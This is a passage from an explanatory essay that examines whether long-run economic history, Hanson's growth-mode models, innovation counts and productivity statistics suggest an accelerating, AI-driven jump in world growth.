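| 1500–1700 | 0.27% | 0.18% | 0.09% |
| 1700–1800 | 0.56% | 0.39% | 0.17% |
| 1800–1850 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
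| 1970–1990 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 2025 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

World product was more than five times as large in 2019 as in 1970. With Roodman's value of B, it should have been growing about two and a half times as fast, but growth had slowed. The IMF expected little change in 2026, forecasting growth of 3.1 per cent.

More than half of the slowdown since 1950–1970 comes from slower population growth. Growth in output per person has fallen much less, and it was faster in 2025 than in any period before 1950. So the table does not show that technological progress has stopped. Output per person can also grow when poor countries adopt existing technology, as China did on a huge scale, but this source of growth ends once they have caught up.

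The slowdown could be temporary. De Long's series contains an earlier one that looks similar. World product grew by 0.15 per cent a year between 1000 and 500 BC, then by only 0.07 per cent a year over the next two thousand years. The economy doubled twice before growth sped up again. It has doubled between two and three times since 1970, so the present slowdown is comparable in length when measured in doublings.

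However, the ancient slowdown appears in the same figures that Garfinkel distrusted. If they are roughly right, a pause this long does not show that acceleration is over, but if they are wrong, we have much less evidence of a long trend that growth might return to.

### Could machines replace the missing people?

In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The last step stopped holding when richer families began to have fewer children. AI Impacts points out that this limit is biological and might not apply if machine intelligence could substitute for human labour. A growing economy could then build more workers regardless of the birth rate.

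Kremer discusses a more general research equation, from the economist Charles Jones, that shows how much the broken link matters:

A′ = gpA^φ

If φ is below 1, a fixed number of people improve technology by a smaller percentage each year. Steady progress then requires a growing population. The United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s. On this model, progress would eventually slow towards zero unless a larger share of people went into research or each researcher became more productive.

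Now suppose that machines can do every job, including research. Let L be the number of machine workers, and suppose that society spends a fixed share of output on building more of them. If land and other resources are plentiful, output is AL, and

L′ = sAL and A′ = gLA^φ

The number of machines grows at the rate sA, which rises as technology improves, and the extra machines improve technology further. Both the number of machines and the level of technology become infinite at a finite date, even if φ is well below 1, so the feedback can overcome the growing difficulty of research. Roodman also found that growth can explode even when ideas are getting harder to find.

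Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that most standard growth models produce explosive growth if machines fully automate both research and production. This conclusion does not depend on the ancient population figures, so it would hold even if Garfinkel were right about them. The essay accepts that the case would then be somewhat weaker, because history would no longer provide an example of the feedback.

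The word "fully" matters because if people still have to do some essential part of the work, their numbers and speed will limit the rest. Machines also need energy, metals and space, which the equations above leave out. Kremer's isolated regions give some reason to think that more people produce more ideas, but those people could do every kind of work their society needed. Population history cannot show whether AI systems can replace researchers to that extent, so answering that question requires evidence about AI.

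World growth of about 3 per cent a year shows no sign of such an explosion, but we should not expect to see one in that figure early on. Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If it doubled every year, it would add only about 1 percentage point to annual world growth while it made up 1 per cent of the economy. Within about four years it would reach a tenth of the economy, and would then add around 10 points to annual growth.

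## Does economic history suggest that another jump in the growth rate is due?

Robin Hanson thought, with reservations, that economic history does suggest another jump. In *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, posted to the Extropians list on 27 September 1998, he complained that believers in a Singularity had neither explained clearly what it was nor offered a coherent argument for it. His own argument was that the time the world economy takes to double has fallen in a few large steps, so it may fall again. He called this the strongest case he had heard for something like a Singularity and gave it "substantial credence", but said that a theory of the next change would add a lot more confidence. Finney, whom he was answering, also found such forecasts hard to believe without a model of why the steps occur.

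Hanson's forecast changed as he revised his work. In his June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he was measuring it in weeks and said he basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century. The figures below come from the May 2000 version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote more cautiously that history "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days.

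### Fitting the growth modes

Hanson took De Long's estimates of world product and replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points from two million BC to 2000. He first modelled world product as a sum of quantities that each grow exponentially. The slowest-growing quantity starts out largest, and overall growth speeds up whenever a faster-growing quantity overtakes the largest one.

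He needed four terms for a good fit, and one of them was hard to interpret. It doubled every 58 years and was the largest from 1730 to 1903. Hanson suspected that it was there only because a plain sum changes too abruptly to match the slow transition from farming to industry. He therefore tried a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

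(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. When a is very large, the economy switches almost at once to whichever mode is larger. When a is between 0 and 1, the modes reinforce each other and the transition is gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time and start, four-term sum | Doubling time and start, CES model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years, from 2 million BC | 224,000 years, from 2 million BC |
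| Farming | 860 years, from 4700 BC | 909 years, from 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years, from 1730 | – |
| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |

The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson found the difference reasonable because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry.

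The average error was 1.8 per cent for the sum and 1.7 per cent for the CES model. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. But each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three, so we should expect his to fit better. The percentages are more useful for comparing curves than for judging accuracy, because some individual errors are much larger. For example, De Long's estimate of world product roughly doubled between 1000 and 500 BC, while a doubling time of 909 years gives growth of only 46 per cent over the same period.

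The most puzzling number is the date for industry, which the March 2000 draft put in 2019. Finney at first thought this was a typo, because he would have expected Western industry to outproduce the world's farms already. Hanson explained that much of the modern non-farming economy must still count as part of the "old" mode. The labels "farming" and "industry" are therefore loose names for two terms in a formula.

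### How fast, and how soon?

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that it would outpace industry by about the same factor as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. Economic history gave him only two such jumps, so he added a third from biology, using the size of the largest animal brain, which had doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared.

| Earlier jump | Speed-up | 6.3 years divided by the speed-up |
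|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 2^7.3, or about 158 | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 2^7.9, or about 239 | 1.4 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 2^7.2, or about 147 | 2.2 weeks |

Using unrounded figures, Hanson estimated a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow almost seven-million-fold in a year.

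The precision disappears if we use the four-term sum. Its industrial doubling time is 15 years and its jumps are much less alike, so the same method gives anything from about three weeks to four years. The two models have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit almost equally well, so the data give little basis for choosing the formula that predicts weeks over the one that also allows years.

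To estimate when the next jump would come, Hanson counted how many times world product had doubled during each growth mode. It doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. In the CES model, it had already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry by 2000, so a jump after as many doublings as farming or hunting would have come in 1976 or 1996. Only brain growth, with 16 doublings, gave a future date, 2072.

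Two of the three dates were in the past because the count includes everything industry added before it became the larger part of the economy. Finney asked how industry could have completed nine doublings when its period had not yet started. Hanson's alternative counts doublings only from 2020. Matching farming's 7.6 doublings, at 6.3 years each, takes 48 years. This method gives 2067, 2075 and, using brain growth, 2120. The four-term sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. These dates span two centuries, so the model is of very little use for predicting when a jump would happen.

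### How the model has done

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data only up to 1900. The four-term sum forecast 35-fold growth in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in De Long's series. The CES model, which he preferred, forecast only 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry in 2060. It did estimate almost the same final doubling time, 6.4 years, and he concluded that estimates of speed were more reliable than estimates of timing.

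We can now extend the test past 2000. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6 per cent a year, but under the CES model the economy need not have reached that rate yet. The model's growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new rates, and the weight on the new rate rises along a logistic curve that reaches one half in 2020. Growth should therefore have been about 5.7 per cent in 2020 and should not pass 10 per cent until about 2200.

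The table compares the formula with the growth rates given earlier. Hanson used the version of De Long's series that allows for new kinds of goods, so the last column adds 0.7 percentage points a year, equivalent to a fourfold increase over two centuries.

| Period | CES model, growth per year | Recorded growth | Recorded growth with allowance for new goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
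| 1950–1970 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| 1970–1990 | 4.5% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 2000–2019 | 5.4% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 5.8% | 3.2% | 3.9% |

The growth rate peaked between 1950 and 1970, whereas in the CES model it keeps rising, and the gap has widened since 2000. On Roodman's figures, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the model implies that it should have grown 2.7-fold. The four-term sum has matched the data better. Its 15-year doubling time is close to the 16 years we get for the same period with the allowance for new goods, or 19 without it.

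The 6.3-year doubling time is the weakest number in the forecast. Hanson estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from data that ended before the curve's midpoint, and the early part of such a curve looks much the same whether the ceiling is high or low. Finney doubted the figure from the start, noting that the Dow Jones share index had taken 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century.

If industry's true doubling time is 19 years, the jump in the growth rate from farming to industry was only 48-fold, and the same method gives a next doubling time of 4 to 21 weeks. That is less extreme than the uncorrected forecast, but still dramatic.

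### A pattern drawn from two jumps

The three speed-ups in the CES model look very similar, but one of them compares brain size with world product, which Hanson wrote were not directly comparable. He included brain size because an economy of human-like creatures seemed to need a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

If we leave out brain growth and treat the exponents of the other two jumps, 7.9 and 7.2, as draws from a normal distribution, the standard 95 per cent range for the next draw runs from −0.15 to 15.25. The next mode could then be anywhere from slightly slower than industry to 39,000 times faster, with a doubling time anywhere from seven years to under an hour and a half. Including brain growth narrows the range of doubling times to between half a week and seven weeks, so almost all the apparent precision comes from accepting animal brains as a third case.

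The hunting mode is also poorly documented. Hanson had only two population estimates for the years before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and about half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BC. He dated the second to 750,000 BC. With that date, growth looks steady, because population doubled every 220,000 years before 750,000 BC and every 250,000 years from then until 10,000 BC, when there were about 4 million people. If the second estimate belongs at 1 million BC instead, growth slowed by almost half, and if it belongs at 500,000 BC, growth sped up by more than half.

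Two months earlier, Hanson's draft had used older population figures. It had two prehistoric modes, with doubling times of 1.37 million and 130,000 years, so the jump between them was only about tenfold. He had a good reason to switch to the newer estimates, which drew on genetic evidence. He added the growth of animal brains in April 2000. Still, the jump to industry is the only one with good data from both before and after, and even its size depends on the formula used.

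Garfinkel considered Hanson's model the neatest alternative to the hyperbola, but his doubts about the ancient data apply here too. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he thought it more likely that growth within each earlier era was messy and stayed below some rough maximum rate. Roodman complained in the same discussion that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in the field, had not specified how random errors arise, which is necessary to show rigorously that one curve fits better than another.

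### What would start a new mode?

Roodman's paper points out that the sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that our ape-like ancestors of two million years ago already had the beginnings of farming and industry, only too small to notice. But a quantity that doubles every 15 years and reaches the size of the farming economy in 1903 would have been 440 doublings, or about 10¹³² times, smaller in 4700 BC, which is far less than one person's output. So industry must have begun at some point, and the formula does not explain why it began when it did.

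Hanson suggested that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. Either idea could explain why modes begin after a similar amount of growth. Neither implies that another mode exists, and Hanson accepted that the economy might already be near its maximum growth rate. Cold Takes sees no very strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern, but considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

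The extrapolation also has to stop somewhere. If the next mode doubled nine times at 2.3 weeks each, it would last 21 weeks. The mode after it, 147 times as fast, would last a day, and the one after that would last ten minutes. Continued forever, the series would make output infinite in less than five months, which Hanson's exponentials were supposed to avoid. He considered such a series unreasonable and expected physical limits to intervene, so his forecast requires the pattern to hold at least once more and then stop.

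Hanson's fullest account of a possible cause is in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Finney forwarded to the Extropians list in October 2004. Land and energy take only a small share of spending, but labour receives about 70 per cent of world income. Machines that could do almost every human job would therefore have a far larger effect than space colonies or new power sources. Hanson thought it could take centuries to write the software for such machines. He expected "uploads", detailed computer simulations of scanned human brains, to come sooner, probably within half a century.

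Finney noticed that this was hard to reconcile with another Hanson paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which concluded from the slow spread of computers that a single new technology was unlikely to push the world economy quickly into very fast growth. The best reply is that computers replaced only some kinds of work, while uploads could replace nearly all work. That difference makes a much higher growth rate possible, but it does not explain why the speed-up should be 150-fold, or how the economy could build factories and power stations within weeks.

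An estimate based on production gives a slower rate. On a Forethought podcast, the physicist Damon Binder described using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He found that it would double roughly once a year. That would be revolutionary, and it falls within the range of the four-term sum, but it is more than 20 times slower than Hanson's forecast.

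### Would anyone see it coming?

Hanson's 2004 essay describes what a new transition might look like if it were as gradual as the one to industry. In this scenario, world growth is 6 per cent in 2039 and 2040, and in 2041 it rises by no more than it often does from year to year. It then reaches 8 per cent in 2042, 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044, 150 per cent in 2045 and 500 per cent in 2046. People who waited for proof of the transition would have only a few years to prepare for the collapse of wages.

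Economists do not expect such a jump soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including employees of AI companies, expected American growth of 2.5 per cent a year. These forecasts are some evidence against an early jump. But if Hanson is right about how sudden the jump would be, growth in total output would look ordinary until shortly before it.

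An earlier sign might be a small part of the economy that already grows at the future rate. Hanson's example was science, where the number of journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. He considered this weak evidence, and he found it in hindsight, whereas someone in 1750 would have had trouble guessing that they should count journals.

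AI is the obvious candidate for a new growth mode today. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, reports an estimate by economists that the American "AI economy" is growing by 2,000 per cent a year, although the growth is hard to see in national output. At that rate it doubles in less than three months. But Hanson himself says that sectors growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down as its size limits them. Rapid growth from a small base would happen both in the early stages of a new mode and in an ordinary boom.

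### Hanson's later tests and doubts

In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson looked for evidence in archaeology. Many researchers had believed in a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which doesn't fit his model. He expected growth to have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until it neared its full farming-era rate about 5,000 years ago. He cited new finds in support, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites.

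These finds count against a revolution 50,000 years ago, but they don't fit his published model well. With a = 2.4, growth would have gone from 10 to 90 per cent of the way to the farming rate in about 2,400 years, not 95,000. The post also describes the transitions as similarly sudden, but in the fitted model the transition to industry is far more gradual relative to the doubling times before and after it.

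The same post restates the forecast as a change "within a century or so" to an economy that doubles every month or faster. A commenter objected that this was hardly a prediction, because if growth took off in 2130, almost none of the post's readers would be alive to check. That objection is fair about the date, but the speed is easier to test, because a jump to a doubling time of five years would be a huge event and would still contradict the forecast.

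Hanson has since become less confident that the jump will come soon. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy, which will shrink once falling birth rates reduce the population. If the economy halves every H years after its peak, its total output from then on will equal what it would have produced in D × log₂(1 + H/D) years if it had kept doubling every D years. With his estimates of 23.9 years for D and 60 for H, that is 43 years. If growth continues for 30 years before the decline begins, the world has about 73 years' worth of innovation left, or three doublings at the recent rate. After that he expects a pause of perhaps several centuries unless someone builds cheap human-level AI first, which he thinks will be hard.

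He still holds to the growth modes. In a 2026 interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he repeated that humanity's capacity once doubled every quarter of a million years, then every thousand, and lately every twenty, and said that an economy of uploads might double every month. But he now fears, and perhaps expects, that this future will be delayed longer than he had hoped. Recent progress in AI has not changed his mind much, and in *AI is Acceleration* (February 2026) he wrote that recent events had not taught us much more about AI's social impact.

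His worry about population points to a gap in the trendline argument. Every past mode in his model ended when a faster one overtook it, so the data include no mode that ended in decline. Extrapolating from them can suggest how large the next jump might be, but not how likely the industrial economy is to shrink before one occurs.

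## Has technological progress slowed down since the mid-twentieth century?

Hanson began his 1998 post on the trendline argument by quoting John Clark, another subscriber to the Extropians list. Clark expected a Singularity, but he wrote that if he had to argue against one, he would say that change was slowing down. He thought that even in the most advanced countries, daily life had changed more between 1899 and 1949 than between 1949 and 1999.

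Maroney made the same comparison from his own life in the 2001 thread. He wrote that he still lived in his parents' world of cars, running water, electric light, aeroplanes and television, and that his CD player was only a better phonograph. Nordmann, writing in IEEE Spectrum, used his grandmother as his example. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Over those years child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent.

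The last figure is the most useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. It also shows why later progress may feel smaller than it is. If 20 in every 100 children die young, an 80 per cent fall in the death rate saves 16 of them. A second 80 per cent fall saves only about three more. The percentage improvement is the same both times, but parents would notice the first far more.

### The future that did not arrive

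In *The Case for Mars*, Robert Zubrin, the engineer whose argument Blackford had criticised, compared technological progress from 1906 to 1966 with progress from 1966 to 1996. He wrote that if the earlier pace had continued, people would already have had videotelephones, solar-powered cars, magnetically levitated trains, fusion reactors, hypersonic flights between continents, cheap and reliable transport to orbit, undersea cities, open-sea farms, and settlements on the Moon and Mars. Instead, he wrote, controversy was holding back nuclear power and biotechnology.

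Blackford found that Zubrin dated technologies inconsistently. Cars, aircraft and electric power all existed before 1906, but Zubrin credited them to the period in which they spread. He credited computers to the period in which they were invented, although most of their development and nearly all of their spread came after 1966. Dating everything by invention would remove cars and aircraft from Zubrin's golden age, and dating everything by spread would move computers to the later period.

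Blackford also thought that Zubrin noticed only large objects that change the landscape, and overlooked electronics inside homes and cars and medicine inside bodies. He believed that the contraceptive pill, which dates from the early 1960s and spread afterwards, had largely overturned Western sexual customs. He saw the missing inventions as a list of what people in the 1960s had expected. He doubted that many people wanted videotelephones, since part of the appeal of a telephone is that nobody can see you.

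He was wrong about that, because video calls are now routine. Reusable rockets have also made it much cheaper to reach orbit, so two of Zubrin's technologies have arrived or nearly arrived. But nobody lives under the sea or on the Moon, and no fusion reactor supplies a power grid. Blackford expected biotechnology of unprecedented power between 1996 and 2026. His forecast did fairly well, since mRNA vaccines and the first approved gene-editing treatments appeared in that period, though gene editing has so far treated few people.

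Blackford's reply removes much of the evidence for a slowdown but offers no measurable evidence in its place. Settling the matter would require a long list of innovations compiled by someone with no stake in the argument.

### Counting innovations per head

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) uses the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages listed in *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval weapons centre, divided the number of events in each year by world population and called the result the rate of innovation.

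If technology had no limit, Huebner reasoned, each person would become more and more productive at inventing, and the rate would rise exponentially. If there was a limit, the rate would follow a bell curve. He allowed for population growth by fitting a modified bell curve, in which P is world population in billions and t is the year:

r = 15.11 P^0.3078 exp(−0.00001732 [P^0.3078 (t − 1832)]²)

This curve peaks in 1873. Huebner forecast that by 2024 it would fall below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate reached in the Dark Ages. He also added up all the innovations under the curve, past and future, and treated the total as the economic limit of technology. On that basis, the world had reached 85 per cent of the limit by 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038.

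But the date of the peak depends on whether we divide by population. The table gives the values we get from his formula with and without that division.

| Year | World population (billions) | Innovations per year per billion people | Innovations per year in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5 | 34 |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 3 | 22 |

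On Huebner's own curve, the total number of innovations kept rising until about 1980. The speed of change depends on the total, because a new medicine changes life as much in a world of eight billion people as in a world of one billion. Innovations per head are a better guide to how hard it is to invent things, but they are a doubtful guide even to that when most population growth takes place in countries too poor to do much research, as Huebner recognised. In *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), Modis read Huebner's finding as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations.

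A reference book may also be unable to show a rising rate, because space is limited and its authors must choose what to include. World population nearly quadrupled in the twentieth century, so Bunch and Hellemans would have had to list nearly four times as many events a year at the century's end as at its start just to keep Huebner's rate constant. They also chose unevenly, listing 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions. Huebner took this as a sign that he was being generous to recent decades.

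Kurzweil called the list arbitrary in Adler's (2005) report on the dispute, *Entering a dark age of innovation*. The list has some independent support. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, a 2012 comparison found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's series and the figures in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray's survey stops at 1950, so it can't confirm anything about the later twentieth century.

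John Smart, the president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted that visible innovation had declined but believed that real progress was accelerating. He told Adler that progress increasingly happens "under the hood", as computation that people no longer recognise as innovation. A modern car may look like an old one, but computers help design it, run the factory and organise the supply of parts. Huebner replied that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, it is probably minor.

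Neither answer is satisfactory. Huebner's would define innovation as whatever historians record. Smart's could be used to dismiss almost any evidence against acceleration, unless the hidden progress has visible results. If machines are improving cars and factories faster and faster, output per hour of work should keep rising, which statistical offices can check.

### What patents add

Huebner's second measure, the number of patents American residents received each year per head of population, peaked in 1916. According to Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005), the rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999, where Huebner's data ended. Smart found in newer figures that it was back at 95 per cent, so the rate had mostly recovered by the time Huebner published. The recovery is not good evidence of acceleration either, since changes in patent law affect the numbers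 and a patent for a trivial improvement counts as much as one for the telephone.

*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) deals with the second problem by comparing the wording of patents since 1840. It treats a patent as important if it differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The important patents came in waves: electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. Clark and Zubrin could point to the gap between the second and third waves, but a wave that began after 1980 fits badly with the long decline Huebner described.

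Vice's *Fundamental innovation peaked in 1870 and that's a good thing* describes a study of American patents by Hyejin Youn and colleagues, who found that since about 1870 inventors have mostly combined or refined existing technologies instead of introducing new basic ones. About 40 per cent of new patents are refinements. This supports Huebner less than it first seems to, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of technologies being combined. Inventors could therefore keep inventing for a very long time without new basic technologies.

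A more recent dispute is about whether new work replaces what came before it. In *Nature* in 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They measured a paper's disruptiveness by averaging scores for the later works that cite the paper, its references, or both. A later work scores +1 if it cites only the paper, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The typical disruptiveness of papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010, and that of patents fell similarly from 1980.

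Critics thought that much of the decline came from gaps in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot show that later papers cite those references too, so any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common for older papers. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that the gaps account for nearly all of the decline, while Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after excluding papers with no listed references. Patent data have a similar weakness, because patents did not consistently cite earlier patents until the 1940s, according to SIEPR's *Which revolution is more historic*.

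The decline, if real, is in average disruptiveness. Park and his colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, and the average fell because researchers published many more works of other kinds. As with Huebner's count, the falling ratio is better evidence of how much effort people now put into each advance than of the pace of progress.

### More researchers for the same growth

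Economists have measured that effort directly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, started from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If researchers stay equally productive, doubling their number should double the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. The table shows some of the results from the 2017 working version of their paper. The crop figures cover only seed research. The disease figures use clinical trials as the measure of research effort and years of life saved as the measure of results.

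| Field | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | 14 | 5 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on what counts as research. For chips, the fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold if we include most of the industry. If we include research on pesticides and other crop protection, the fall for corn is only 12-fold, and productivity for cotton rises. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s before it declined. But most of the results show a decline, and research productivity also fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies studied.

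For the American economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. Research productivity, which is this growth divided by research effort, fell 41-fold, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold. Growth itself fell by less than half. Progress has therefore continued, but people have to double their research effort every 13 years to keep it going at the same rate.

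The fall in chip researchers' productivity weakens the argument from Moore's law, even though the trend was real. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. If researchers had still been as productive as in 1971, that effort would have doubled the number every six weeks.

Research effort also cannot keep rising like this forever. If one worker in a hundred does research and the workforce stops growing, doubling the number of researchers every 13 years would turn everyone into a researcher within about 86 years. Steady growth that depends on rising effort is easier to interrupt than it looks on a graph, because it would slow down if companies merely stopped increasing their research budgets.

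Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that Bloom and colleagues' result depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea about chips raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead, researchers became about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life instead of percentages, but they kept percentages for crop yields, which, like life expectancy, rose roughly in a straight line.

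This is a good objection to the title, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been more accurate. But that is the relevant question for a forecast of accelerating progress, because growth has to be at least exponential before it can be faster than exponential. The chip result is therefore still useful for assessing the Singularity, even if the objection is right.

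Guzey and colleagues make a better argument about new fields. A study of mechanical gears a century ago would have missed the transistor, and research productivity can fall in every old field while progress in a new one is easy. Bloom and colleagues answer with their figures for the whole economy, which include new fields. Those figures rely on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues don't accept as a measure of innovation, so this part of the disagreement is about whether economic statistics can measure progress at all.

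### What the productivity figures show

The economist Robert Gordon believes growth trends show that technological progress has slowed. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that the century after 1870 brought improvements that can happen only once, such as running water and electric light in the home. Computers later produced a shorter revival in growth. As Bloom and colleagues summarise his forecast, the strong productivity growth of 1996 to 2004 was temporary, and growth would at best return to the lower rates of 1973 to 1996.

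Output per hour is the simplest measure of this, and the United States has a consistent series for it since 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, gives these growth rates for businesses outside farming:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
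| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Gordon's forecast looked accurate until 2019 but has looked too pessimistic since. Even so, the recovery is little evidence of acceleration. Output per hour is growing about as fast as it was nearly eight decades ago, despite the transistor, the internet and AI. At 2.3 per cent a year, it doubles every 30 years, compared with every 32 years on average since 1947.

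The choice of dates can make growth look faster or slower. RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress* gives American growth of only 1.4 per cent a year for 2005 to 2025, because that period includes the slow 2010s. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* gives 2.7 per cent from the start of 2023 to late 2025, a period that starts when growth began to pick up, which makes the recovery look stronger.

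Figures for single quarters are even less reliable. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 showed output per hour growing at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but a month later this was revised to 4.9 per cent. For manufacturing, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported growth of 0.3 per cent, which the later release revised to a fall of 0.5 per cent. Revisions can also change estimates of the longer trend. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its growth rate for the years since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it had estimated.

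Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that economists and policymakers expect heavy spending on AI to produce significant gains. The statistics alone can't confirm this or show how much of the recovery is due to AI, because output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment of any kind, or when companies keep producing while they hire few people. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s to 2.3 per cent since. AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because chatbots became popular only in late 2022, but if it did, it would have added 0.8 percentage points a year.

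The productivity figures may understate recent progress, because statisticians have trouble measuring improvements in quality, and free services such as web search add little to measured output. But statisticians had the same trouble in the past. No productivity series fully reflects the value of antibiotics or of the fall in child mortality during Nordmann's grandmother's lifetime. Measurement error could hide an acceleration only if the statistics understated progress by much more now than they did then, and nobody in this dispute has shown that they do.

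The historian Ian Morris offers a different defence in an interview, *Whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*. He thinks people are creating wildly new technologies whose effects have not yet shown up in economic growth. This is possible, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. But if productivity is a late indicator of progress, anyone who makes this argument has to show that progress is accelerating with evidence other than growth figures.

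### How one field can race ahead

The records of the chip industry and the wider economy can both be accurate, even though they differ so much. In a hypothetical economy that produces only computing and haircuts, half of all working hours are initially spent on each. Computing improves by 20 per cent a year and haircutting by 1 per cent, and people always want the two in the same proportions.

In the first year, output per hour grows by nearly 10 per cent. After 20 years, computing takes so little work that 97 per cent of all hours go into haircuts, and growth has fallen to 1.5 per cent, even though neither industry is improving more slowly than before. If computing then starts improving by 40 per cent a year, total growth rises only to 1.9 per cent. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, because the parts of the economy that improve slowly take up a growing share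 of working hours.

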